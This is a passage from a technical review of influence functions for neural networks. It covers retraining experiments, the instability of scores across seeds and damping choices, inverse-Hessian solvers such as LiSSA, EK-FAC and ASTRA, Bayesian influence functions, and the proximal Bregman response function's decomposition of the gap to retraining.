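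They then used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets with standard image classifiers: LeNet, an early convolutional network with 44,000 parameters, and the much deeper VGG and ResNet families. For each network they used two test images, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and the 40 most influential training images. Retraining took 6% of the original number of steps. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation.

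| Dataset and network | Highest-loss image, weight decay | Median-loss image, weight decay | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| MNIST, VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.49 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
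| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

The first column for MNIST suggests that influence estimates fail as networks get deeper, but the rest of the table follows this pattern less clearly. For the highest-loss image, the estimates for all the VGG and ResNet networks were better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 is the harder dataset. Basu and colleagues suggest that this is because networks of similar depth are less over-parameterized on CIFAR-10. Another possibility is that large networks fit MNIST so closely that deleting one image changes almost nothing, which leaves little for the estimates to predict.

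Weight decay doesn't help consistently either. On CIFAR-10, correlations were higher without it for VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18, but lower for LeNet and ResNet-50. The "with" and "without" results may also be for different test images, since each trained network has its own highest-loss image.

Many of the differences are too small to interpret. With 40 training images, a measured Pearson correlation of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.51, so we can infer little from the order of the deep networks on MNIST. The rise from 0.67 to 0.79 for VGG13 without weight decay could also be chance. The drop from 0.95 for the small CNN to 0.24 for ResNet-50 is far too large to be chance, as is LeNet's drop from 0.81 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay.

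Influence estimates did much worse for a ResNet-18 with weight decay on CIFAR-100 than for the small CNN on MNIST. Over eight test images, the ResNet-18's Pearson and Spearman correlations were 0.15 and 0.11, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for the CNN.

The last experiment used a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters and ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. For each test image, they deleted each of the 50 most influential training images and retrained for two epochs (passes over the data), about 5% of the original training time. All the correlations were below 0.15.

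They also checked whether the original network had finished training by training it for two more epochs on all the data. Its accuracy barely changed, but the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The fall must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the gila monster's started at only 0.081. The extra training alone therefore cut the kit fox's loss by about a quarter and nearly doubled the gila monster's. Deleting one of 1.2 million images probably has a far smaller effect.

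### What the design does to the correlations

An influence estimate can differ from the result of retraining because the estimate is wrong or because retraining measures a different quantity. Several choices in these experiments affect the correlation between the two without changing the quality of the estimates.

The number of test points can affect the result. The small CNN's correlations varied from 0.38 to 0.92 between test images, so a result from one or two images could have been very different with others. Using the highest-loss image probably raises the correlation, because its large gradient makes the effects of deletions easier to measure. In the table, the median-loss image usually has the lower correlation.

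The choice of training examples matters at least as much. Suppose each actual effect equals the estimate plus an unrelated error of typical size 1. If the estimates in the tested set have a spread of 3, the Pearson correlation is 0.95. If their spread is 1/3, the correlation is 0.32, even though the errors are the same size. The most influential examples usually include some with unusually large scores, so selecting them widens the spread and raises the correlation. This may be why the small CNN did so much worse around the 30th percentile, where the scores varied less. But the top 40 of 60,000 examples can also have very similar scores, in which case selecting them lowers the correlation. Neither result measures how well the estimates rank the whole training set.

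Warm-start retraining also has opposing effects. It tends to raise the correlation by keeping the network near its old parameters. But the formula estimates the position of the new minimum, and a short run may not get there. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ cover a fraction

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T$$

of the distance to the new minimum. If $\eta\lambda T=3$, this is about 95%, but if $\eta\lambda T=0.1$, it is only about a tenth. Short retraining therefore misses most of the change along flat directions, which are the ones where the formula predicts the largest movement. If some training examples mainly affect flat directions and others steep ones, the retrained effects can also come out in a different order.

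Basu and colleagues defend retraining from the old parameters by comparing it with retraining from scratch, which gave similar parameters and similar correlations. They acknowledge that retraining from scratch takes a lot of compute even for moderately sized networks, and the comparison doesn't show that the two methods would agree in the ImageNet runs.

The ImageNet drift of 0.679 would not affect the correlation if the extra two epochs had lowered the kit fox's loss by that amount in every retraining run, because adding a constant to every measurement leaves a correlation unchanged. Drift distorts the correlation when it differs between runs. If this random drift were much larger than the effects of the deletions, even a perfect influence estimate would have a correlation near zero. Basu and colleagues observed high variability among the retraining results, so the ImageNet correlations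 are weak evidence about the estimates themselves.

They recommend deleting groups on this scale because a group has a larger effect. Their preliminary group experiments gave correlations of only 0.01 to 0.21 for a ResNet-18 on MNIST and 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. These results make it harder to blame noise alone for the low scores, but a larger deletion also makes the omitted higher-order terms larger, so the results don't isolate another cause.

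### Repeating the Iris experiment

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

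The criticism has some merit. With at most 25 training flowers, a drop from 0.82 to 0.56 could well be chance, although Basu and colleagues report that the correlation fell consistently as they added units. The difference between 0.97 and 0.508 is much harder to explain by chance, and Epifano and colleagues also found better estimates with regularization.

But the new experiment differed substantially from the original. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only with respect to the last layer's parameters, and on Iris they retrained only that layer. The trained part is then a logistic regression, as in Koh and Liang's Inception experiments, so it is not surprising that adding hidden layers made little difference. They also deleted the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of those with the highest influence. Their result shows that last-layer estimates can be stable as a network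 grows, but it provides little evidence about estimates that cover all the layers.

Their experiments on larger networks agree with the original study. They compared a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and repeated each experiment ten times. Only the small network on MNIST had a significant Spearman correlation, and performance fell sharply as the number of parameters increased. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each parameter instead of a single value, gave the best estimates on Iris but had no clear advantage in these experiments.

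Epifano and colleagues also criticize the Spearman correlation. In one of their examples, two networks scored about 0.85, but the estimates were close to the actual effects (apart from scale) in one and far from them in the other. This is a good reason to distrust a high score, but it can't explain the low scores of deep networks, where the estimated and actual orders differ.

Their objection to warm-start retraining is more relevant. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST. They take the fluctuations as a sign that the network had left its original minimum, which would invalidate a local estimate. Noise from training on small batches, or a learning rate that is too high near a minimum, could also cause them. In either case, such a run is a poor reference for an effect as small as that of deleting one training example.

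They also suggest that large datasets may need higher-order approximations, because the weight of one example, $1/n$, becomes too small for a first-order estimate to resolve. According to the series, however, the relative error of a first-order estimate shrinks with the change in weight if the curvature is fixed. A small $1/n$ makes the effect of removing an example hard to measure by retraining, but a more accurate prediction doesn't make it easier to measure.

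Epifano and colleagues say they could not establish exactly where or why the validation procedures fail, and they found no remedy that worked on the larger networks. Their paper therefore weakens the case against influence functions but gives little reason to trust them.

### Scores that change between training runs

A different kind of instability appears when we train the same network twice. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images to distinguish two handwritten digits or two handwritten letters. They varied the initialization, the order of the data or the batch size, and kept everything else fixed. For each test image, they correlated the influence scores of all the training images between pairs of networks.

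The table gives the Pearson correlations between networks with different initializations. TracIn adds up products of training and test gradients at several checkpoints, and gradient cosine measures the angle between the two gradients at the end of training.

| Method | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.043 | 0.008 |
| Influence function | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| TracIn, from checkpoints | 0.782 | 0.791 |
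| Gradient cosine | 0.955 | 0.963 |

Changing the data order or the batch size gave similarly low values for the first two rows. All the networks trained successfully, classifying the images with accuracies between 0.95 and 1. The influence functions used the exact inverse Hessian, with damping, and K and Søgaard note that the scores were very sensitive to small changes in the damping.

The scores were partly reproducible. When two networks started from different initializations, about 26% of the training images in the top tenth by influence were the same for both, compared with 10% by chance. For leave-one-out retraining, the overlap was about 19% on digits and 12% on letters.

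K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is a poor gold standard in deep learning, since its results change with the random seed. This matters when deleting harmful examples before training a new network, because the examples that harmed one network may not harm the next. The influence estimates may still be right for the network on which they were computed. Basu and colleagues trained the small CNN and LeNet from several initializations on MNIST, and the correlation between estimates and warm-start retraining varied little, so estimates can match this retraining for each network and still differ between networks.

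Stability also does not prove accuracy, since a method that returned the same wrong list for every network would get a perfect score on this test. Gradient cosine returns nearly the same list for every network partly because it ignores curvature. Influence functions take curvature into account, which makes them unstable when the Hessian is nearly singular.

Averaging over several networks should reduce the noise. K and Søgaard averaged the scores from 20 networks and compared the result with the average from another 20. On the digits, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.238 to 0.595 for leave-one-out retraining and from 0.811 to 0.939 for checkpoint TracIn. For influence functions, it stayed close to zero. A few networks with nearly singular Hessians may have produced scores large enough to dominate the average, but the experiment doesn't test this. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*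 (2025) found that leave-one-out effects become predictable with hundreds of seeds per deletion, even when noise obscures them in a single run.

### When wider networks are easier to predict

On Iris, the influence estimates got worse as the network grew wider. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, found that the effect of deleting an example becomes easier to predict in extremely wide networks if the estimate includes higher-order terms.

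Their networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 to 80,000 ReLU units and one output. They trained only the first layer, with squared error and a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the distance from the initial parameters. In a network this wide, each parameter moves so little during training that the output is almost linear in the parameters. The trained network behaves like kernel regression with a similarity function called the neural tangent kernel, which depends only on the architecture and the initialization. For kernel regression with squared error, an exact formula gives the effect of deleting an example without retraining.

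Zhang and Zhang compared this formula with actual retraining on two sets of 5,000 images, one of the digits 7 and 9 and the other of cars and planes. For the 40 most influential training images, the Pearson correlation was between 0.97 and 1.00 and the Spearman correlation between 0.86 and 0.97. On both datasets, both correlations rose as the network got wider.

They also worked out what the standard first-order estimate becomes in the same limit. Write $r_i$ for the error of the trained network on training example $i$ (prediction minus label), $r_{\text{test}}$ for its error on the test point, and $\alpha_i$ for the weight that the label of example $i$ has in the test prediction. The first-order estimate of the removal effect is

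$$\alpha_i\,r_{\text{test}}\,r_i.$$

In the exact effect, the error that the network makes on example $i$ after training without it replaces $r_i$. There is also a term in $\alpha_i^2$ from the curvature of the test loss, which is usually small. For kernel regression, the error after deletion is $r_i/(1-h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the leverage of the example. The main part of the exact effect is therefore

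$$\frac{\alpha_i\,r_{\text{test}}\,r_i}{1-h_i},$$

and the factor missing from the first-order estimate is the one that a Newton step supplies.

This explains why regularization matters here. Zhang and Zhang prove that, apart from the small curvature term, the first-order estimate misses at least a fraction $\lambda_{\min}/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda)$ of the effect of deleting an example, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. That fraction is the lowest leverage an example can have. As the regularization $\lambda$ goes to zero, every example's leverage goes to 1. In that limit, the network fits each training label exactly, so the gradients vanish and the first-order estimate goes to zero, even though deleting an example still changes the network.

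In this neural network, truncating at first order causes most of the error, and correcting for leverage repairs it. With leverage near 1, adding only the second-order term would help little.

The result doesn't directly explain the low correlations in deep networks, since leaving out leverage changes a ranking only if the leverages differ. Leverages do differ, and Zhang and Zhang found larger relative errors for training images in sparse regions of the data, where an example has few similar neighbors and probably more leverage. These differences can change a ranking, but Zhang and Zhang measured the size of the errors, not how much the ranking changed.

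The setting also differs greatly from a ResNet. The theorem requires a width that grows with the eighth power of the number of training examples, although the experiments worked well with much narrower networks. In an ordinary deep network, the hidden features change during training, so a fixed kernel can fail to approximate the network.

### Fragility under small changes to the test image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) use "fragile" differently in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They call an explanation fragile if a barely visible change to the test image substantially changes the explanation but not the predicted label. They don't examine whether the influence scores match the results of retraining.

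To test influence functions, Ghorbani and colleagues used an Inception network with all but the last layer frozen, and trained that layer on 1,000 images to distinguish roses from sunflowers. The attack is simple because changing the test image affects only its gradient, $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$, in the influence formula, while the rest, $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, stays fixed. They calculated how each pixel of the test image affects the influence scores of the three most influential training images, then changed every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers those scores.

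Across 200 test images, an average of only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. For one sunflower image, the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the image was a sunflower. Random changes of similar size had a much smaller effect, lowering the rank correlation to about 0.8.

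Because only the last layer was trainable, the loss was convex, and the first-order estimates may have been quite accurate for both versions of each image. If so, retraining would have shown the same change in the ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about pixel-based explanations, which they say correctly measure the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs. Higher-order terms would not help here, because even the exact effect of removing a training example can change when the test image does.

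Other work examines how the scores respond to changes in the model or the training data. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) considers someone who alters a model to change its influence scores while keeping its test accuracy, and distinguishes this from the approximation errors in deep networks. In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) try to guarantee that the order of two training examples will stay the same under any small shift in the training data. For TRAK scores from a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they could guarantee none of the pairs when they measured shifts by ordinary distance between features, and 68.7% when they rescaled the distance to account for how much each feature direction varies in the data. These are worst-case guarantees for two different kinds of shift, so the failure to guarantee any pairs under the first does not mean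 that any ranking changed.

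## Singular curvature, damping and what a damped score estimates

Several experiments that found influence estimates fragile added damping to the Hessian, because the Hessian of a typical deep network has no usable inverse without it. Three of the influence formula's assumptions fail in such a network.

- Some directions are flat. If a network has far more parameters than training outputs, many parameter changes leave every training output the same. When the training loss depends only on those outputs, its curvature in such directions is zero, so $H^{-1}$ does not exist.
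- Some directions curve downward. A network that has not reached a minimum can have negative eigenvalues in its Hessian, and the formula then predicts movement in the wrong direction.
- The gradient is not zero. The derivation follows a curve of minimizers that passes through the trained parameters, but if training stopped early, the curve doesn't pass through them.

### How one flat direction can decide a ranking

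Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second. The gradient of the test loss is $(1,\,0.1)$. Training example A has gradient $(1,\,0)$ and example B has gradient $(0.2,\,0.05)$. With damping $\mu$, the estimated removal effect of B, multiplied by $n$, is

$$\frac{1\times0.2}{1+\mu}+\frac{0.1\times0.05}{0.001+\mu}.$$

Without damping, this is $0.2+5=5.2$. The second direction supplies 2% of the plain dot product between the two gradients but 96% of the score.

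| Damping $\mu$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.20 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.23 |

B ranks first when the damping is below about 0.005, and A ranks first above that. The model and the data are the same in every row.

Negative curvature makes damping even harder to choose. If the second curvature were −0.001, the undamped score of B would be −4.8. Damping of 0.0011 would leave a curvature of only 0.0001 and raise the score to about 50. The damping therefore has to be well above the magnitude of the most negative curvature, which nobody knows exactly in a large network.

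### The Gauss–Newton matrix

Engineers usually remove the negative curvature by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Write $y$ for the network's outputs on one example, $J$ for their derivatives with respect to the parameters, and $H_y$ for the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The chain rule splits the Hessian of that example's loss into two parts:

$$\nabla^2L=J^\top H_y\,J+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_k}\,\nabla^2y_k.$$

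The first part has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are. The second part comes from the curvature of the network and can have eigenvalues of either sign. It shrinks as the network fits the example, because $\partial L/\partial y_k$ goes to zero. The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ is the average of the first part over the training set.

$G$ is still singular, since a parameter change that leaves all the training outputs alone has no curvature in it. Adding $\mu I$ fixes this, and the score becomes

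$$\nabla f^\top(G+\mu I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

where $f$ is the chosen output and $\theta_s$ stands for the parameters at which training stopped. As Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, point out, very large damping reduces this to plain gradient similarity. The damping therefore controls how much of the curvature correction survives.

### Solving for the inverse-Hessian-vector product

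For a network with millions of parameters, $G$ is too large to store, let alone invert. Iterative solvers only need to multiply $G$ by vectors, which software can do without storing $G$. They solve $(G+\mu I)v=b$ for $v$, where $b$ is the gradient of the chosen output.

*Conjugate gradients* solves $(G+\mu I)v=b$ by minimizing $\tfrac12v^\top(G+\mu I)v-b^\top v$. Each step moves in a direction that does not undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes in at most as many steps as there are parameters, and in practice people stop much sooner. Each step needs one product with $G+\mu I$, which requires a pass over the training data. Estimating the product from a small random batch would be faster, but conjugate gradients works poorly with the resulting noise.

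*LiSSA*, the randomized method that Koh and Liang used, tolerates noise better. It repeats the update

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha(G+\mu I)v+\alpha b,$$

with a new random batch for $G$ each time, and averages several runs. The step size $\alpha$ must be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress along flat directions slow. Starting from zero, $T$ steps recover a fraction $1-(1-\alpha(\sigma+\mu))^T$ of the solution along a direction with curvature $\sigma$. Short warm-start retraining covers a similar fraction of the distance to the new minimum.

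Stopping early therefore has nearly the same effect as more damping. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that the extra damping is about $1/(\alpha T)$. In the two-parameter example with $\alpha=0.5$ and no explicit damping, B scores 0.44 after 100 steps and 2.17 after 1,000. A scores 1 in both cases, so which example ranks first depends on the number of solver steps.

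*EK-FAC*, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces $G$ with a matrix that is easy to invert. It works as follows:

1. Ignore all curvature between different layers, so that each layer has its own block.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for one example is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients arriving from the layer above. Assume that the two are statistically independent. The block then factors into a small matrix for the inputs and a small matrix for the gradients.
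3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices and combine them into eigenvectors for the whole block.
4. Re-estimate the curvature along each combined eigenvector from the data, add the damping, and divide.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full block would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC computes the decomposition once per model and reuses it for every test example, which makes the method practical for language models. But its assumptions hold only approximately, and more data or computing time does not remove the resulting error.

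### What a more accurate solve gains

Wang and colleagues combine EK-FAC with iteration in a method called ASTRA. Writing $P$ for the EK-FAC matrix and $\tilde\mu$ for its damping, the update is

$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha(P+\tilde\mu I)^{-1}\big[(G+\mu I)v-b\big].$$

The bracket is zero only at the correct solution, whatever $P$ is. Errors in EK-FAC can therefore slow the iteration down but don't bias the result. With $v=0$, $\alpha=1$ and equal damping, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it. Because $P$ roughly equalizes the curvature, flat directions no longer converge much more slowly than steep ones. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps, whereas LiSSA can need thousands. Wang and colleagues compared convergence in four settings. One step size worked for ASTRA in all four, while the best step size for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1.

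They tested the scores by retraining on 100 random halves of the data and computing the LDS. The models were small fully connected networks, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting and reached an LDS of about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the scores over models trained with different random seeds often raised this to about 0.6. ASTRA's gain over EK-FAC was largest for the ResNet-9, where the averaged scores reached 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC, which makes further simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers.

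Both methods used the same damping and the same first-order formula, so the improvement came from solving the linear system more accurately. A low LDS for an influence method is therefore weak evidence that higher-order terms are missing, unless the solver is known to be accurate.

The experiments also show that strong damping loses useful information from low-curvature directions. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, Wang and colleagues set the damping to 0.0001. They then kept only the part of the solution along directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Discarding the flatter directions lowered the LDS substantially. With the plain series, the components along steep directions converged early, but the LDS kept rising as those along flat directions converged. ASTRA's advantage over the plain series was also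 larger at this low damping than at the values used in the main comparison.

Damping suppresses flat directions, where the quadratic approximation is least trustworthy and numerical errors grow most. These results complicate that rationale, because flat directions also carry much of the information about which examples matter. This is consistent with K and Søgaard's finding that small changes in damping greatly altered the scores. Since no damping value is clearly right, anyone who reports influence scores for a deep network should also report how the ranking changes with the damping and the number of solver steps.

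### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it, whose probability density is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\beta_iL(z_i,\theta)-\frac\gamma2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2\Big).$$

The weights $\beta_i$ are normally 1. The last term keeps the cloud near the trained parameters, and $\gamma$ controls how tightly. The influence of example $i$ is then the derivative of the average output with respect to $\beta_i$. Differentiating both the exponential and the constant that normalizes it gives

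$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[f]}{\partial\beta_i}=-\mathbb E\big[f\,L(z_i,\theta)\big]+\mathbb E[f]\,\mathbb E\big[L(z_i,\theta)\big]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,f(\theta)\big).$$

If the losses on a training example and a test example tend to rise and fall together across the cloud, the training example helps on the test example.

Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch, pulls the parameters back toward $\theta_s$ and adds random noise. They record the losses on all the training and test examples during sampling and compute the covariances at the end.

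Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, write the leading term of this covariance as the product of the two gradients weighted by the inverse of a damped Hessian, which is the damped score with $\gamma$ as the damping. The remaining terms involve second and higher derivatives of the two losses. If both losses are at a minimum and curve upward along the same direction, the damped score is zero even though the covariance is not.

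The covariance can also exist where the classical derivative does not. In the earlier example with training loss $\theta^4/4$, extra weight on an example with slope 1 moved the minimizer infinitely fast at first. If $n$ examples each have loss $\theta^4/4$, the average of $\theta$ over the cloud moves at a finite rate of about $0.68/\sqrt n$ per unit of $\beta$, even with $\gamma=0$.

Kreer and colleagues say that their method captures higher-order interactions among parameters. These higher-order terms describe the shape of the loss around the trained parameters. The method is still first-order in the sense used so far, because the covariance is a first derivative with respect to the training weights. A group's score is therefore the sum of its members' scores. With $\gamma=0$, the method gives −0.5 for removing $(2,6)$ from the five-point regression, the same as the first-order estimate,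 while the true change is −1.

In Kreer and colleagues' retraining experiments, the method matched the best classical approximations and often outperformed strong ones. On an Inception network, the method and EK-FAC ranked similar or identical training images as the most influential. On Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked words to their translations and digits to their spellings. Those matches look sensible, but only the retraining results are evidence about the effects of removing training data.

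The method requires no decomposition and works with any differentiable network, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. Its main computational burden is that each draw requires running the network on all the training and test examples being compared, so 1,000 draws take 1,000 passes. Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC when there are many test examples. They recommend their own method when there are few, or when the user wants a score for every pair of words or word fragments, since one set of draws gives all those scores.

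Sampling still requires choosing a damping value. The scores depend on $\gamma$ and on a temperature that sets how widely the samples spread, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to choose either. Sampling accurately around a singular minimum is also difficult, so the draws can be biased.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Damping makes the solve possible, but it also changes what the score estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identify the new target, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the parameter vector that minimizes

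$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nD_i(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac\mu2\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2,$$

with $\varepsilon=-1/n$ for removal.

The first term penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the amount by which the loss at the new output $y$ exceeds its tangent at the old output $y_s$:

$$D_i=L_i(y)-L_i(y_s)-\nabla L_i(y_s)^\top(y-y_s).$$

For squared error, $D_i$ is $\tfrac12(y-y_s)^2$, so it acts like a training loss whose labels are the model's old outputs. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so $D_i$ is never negative, and it equals zero at the old outputs. The trained parameters therefore minimize the first term even if training stopped early.

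The second term changes the weight of example $z$. The third is the damping, which now appears as a penalty on distance from the trained parameters.

To get from here to the damped score, make three approximations. Treat the outputs as linear in the parameters, replace each $D_i$ with its quadratic approximation, and keep only the slope of $L(z,\theta)$. With $\Delta=\theta-\theta_s$, the objective becomes

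$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_s)^\top\Delta+\tfrac\mu2\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $\Delta=-\varepsilon(G+\mu I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$, which is the damped Gauss–Newton estimate. It needs neither an exact minimum nor an invertible Hessian.

Removing $(2,6)$ from the five-point regression changes the slope by −1. With damping of 0.4, the PBRF gives −0.667 and the first-order estimate gives −0.4. The damped infinite series from earlier also converged to −0.667. Adding higher-order terms to a damped estimate therefore moves it toward the PBRF but doesn't close any gap between the PBRF and retraining.

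### Splitting the gap to retraining into five parts

Bae and colleagues measure how much each approximation contributes by starting with training a new network and changing the procedure one step at a time until it computes the influence estimate.

- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the original initialization and retraining from the trained parameters. It arises when the loss has many minima.
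- The **proximity gap** appears on adding the damping penalty to warm-start retraining.
- The **non-convergence gap** comes from replacing the ordinary training loss with the Bregman term, which removes the effect of simply training for longer.
- The **linearization error** separates the PBRF from its linearized version.
- The **solver error** separates the linearized PBRF from the estimate that LiSSA actually returns.

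For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. Retraining from the trained parameters lasted half as long as the original training. The MLPs in the table are fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and the Transformer is a two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection.

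| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MLP, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
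| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The CIFAR-10 results look similar. For the four image classifiers, the proximity and non-convergence gaps ranged from 2.9 to 6.5, and the linearization error was at most 0.001.

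A higher-order term can reduce only the linearization error. For single deletions in the image networks, that error is thousands of times smaller than the largest gap, so even a perfect infinite series would leave the disagreement with retraining almost unchanged. The error is relatively larger in the Transformer, but still only about a sixth of that model's smallest gap.

The table doesn't show that the linear approximation is accurate, though. Deleting one example from thousands should barely change the outputs, so an error of 0.001 could be large compared with that change. The correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss are more informative. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman correlation, for single deletions from a tenth of MNIST.

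| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Retraining from initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With 20 deletions, a correlation below about 0.44 cannot be distinguished from zero, and most of the correlations with retraining are below that. Agreement with the PBRF is far better for every network, though the Spearman correlation of 0.52 for LeNet leaves some room for a better approximation or solver. In the published version, Bae and colleagues also compare an MLP with logistic regression. The Pearson correlation with retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression and 0.032 for the MLP, but the MLP's correlation with the PBRF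 was 0.974.

Damping also affects how much of the error is attributed to each source. A strong penalty keeps the parameters close to where they started, where a linear approximation works well. When Bae and colleagues raised the damping on an MNIST network, the linearization and solver errors fell but the proximity gap grew. With weaker damping, some of the proximity gap would therefore be counted as linearization error.

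They also found that wider networks had less linearization error, as Zhang and Zhang's results on very wide networks would suggest. Weight decay reduced all five parts. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues reported. Linearization error rose sharply with the share of data deleted, so the case for higher-order terms remains stronger for groups than for single examples.

The five-point regression illustrates the effect of extra training. Suppose training stopped at a slope of 1.8 instead of 2. Retraining fully without $(2,6)$ takes the slope to 1, a change of −0.8. But further training on all the data would have raised the slope by 0.2, so the deletion accounts for −1. The undamped PBRF gives −1.2. It removes the drift toward 2 but overstates the effect of the deletion, because the early stop left the deleted point with a larger gradient than it has at the minimum.

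Bae and colleagues also tried correcting for this drift. They continued training once with the example and once without it, added the difference in parameters to the original network, and evaluated the test loss there. This kept the comparison near the original network and raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.05 to 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST. Much of the disagreement with warm-start retraining in these MLPs therefore came from training for longer rather than from errors in the influence estimates.

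### Correcting group estimates under the PBRF

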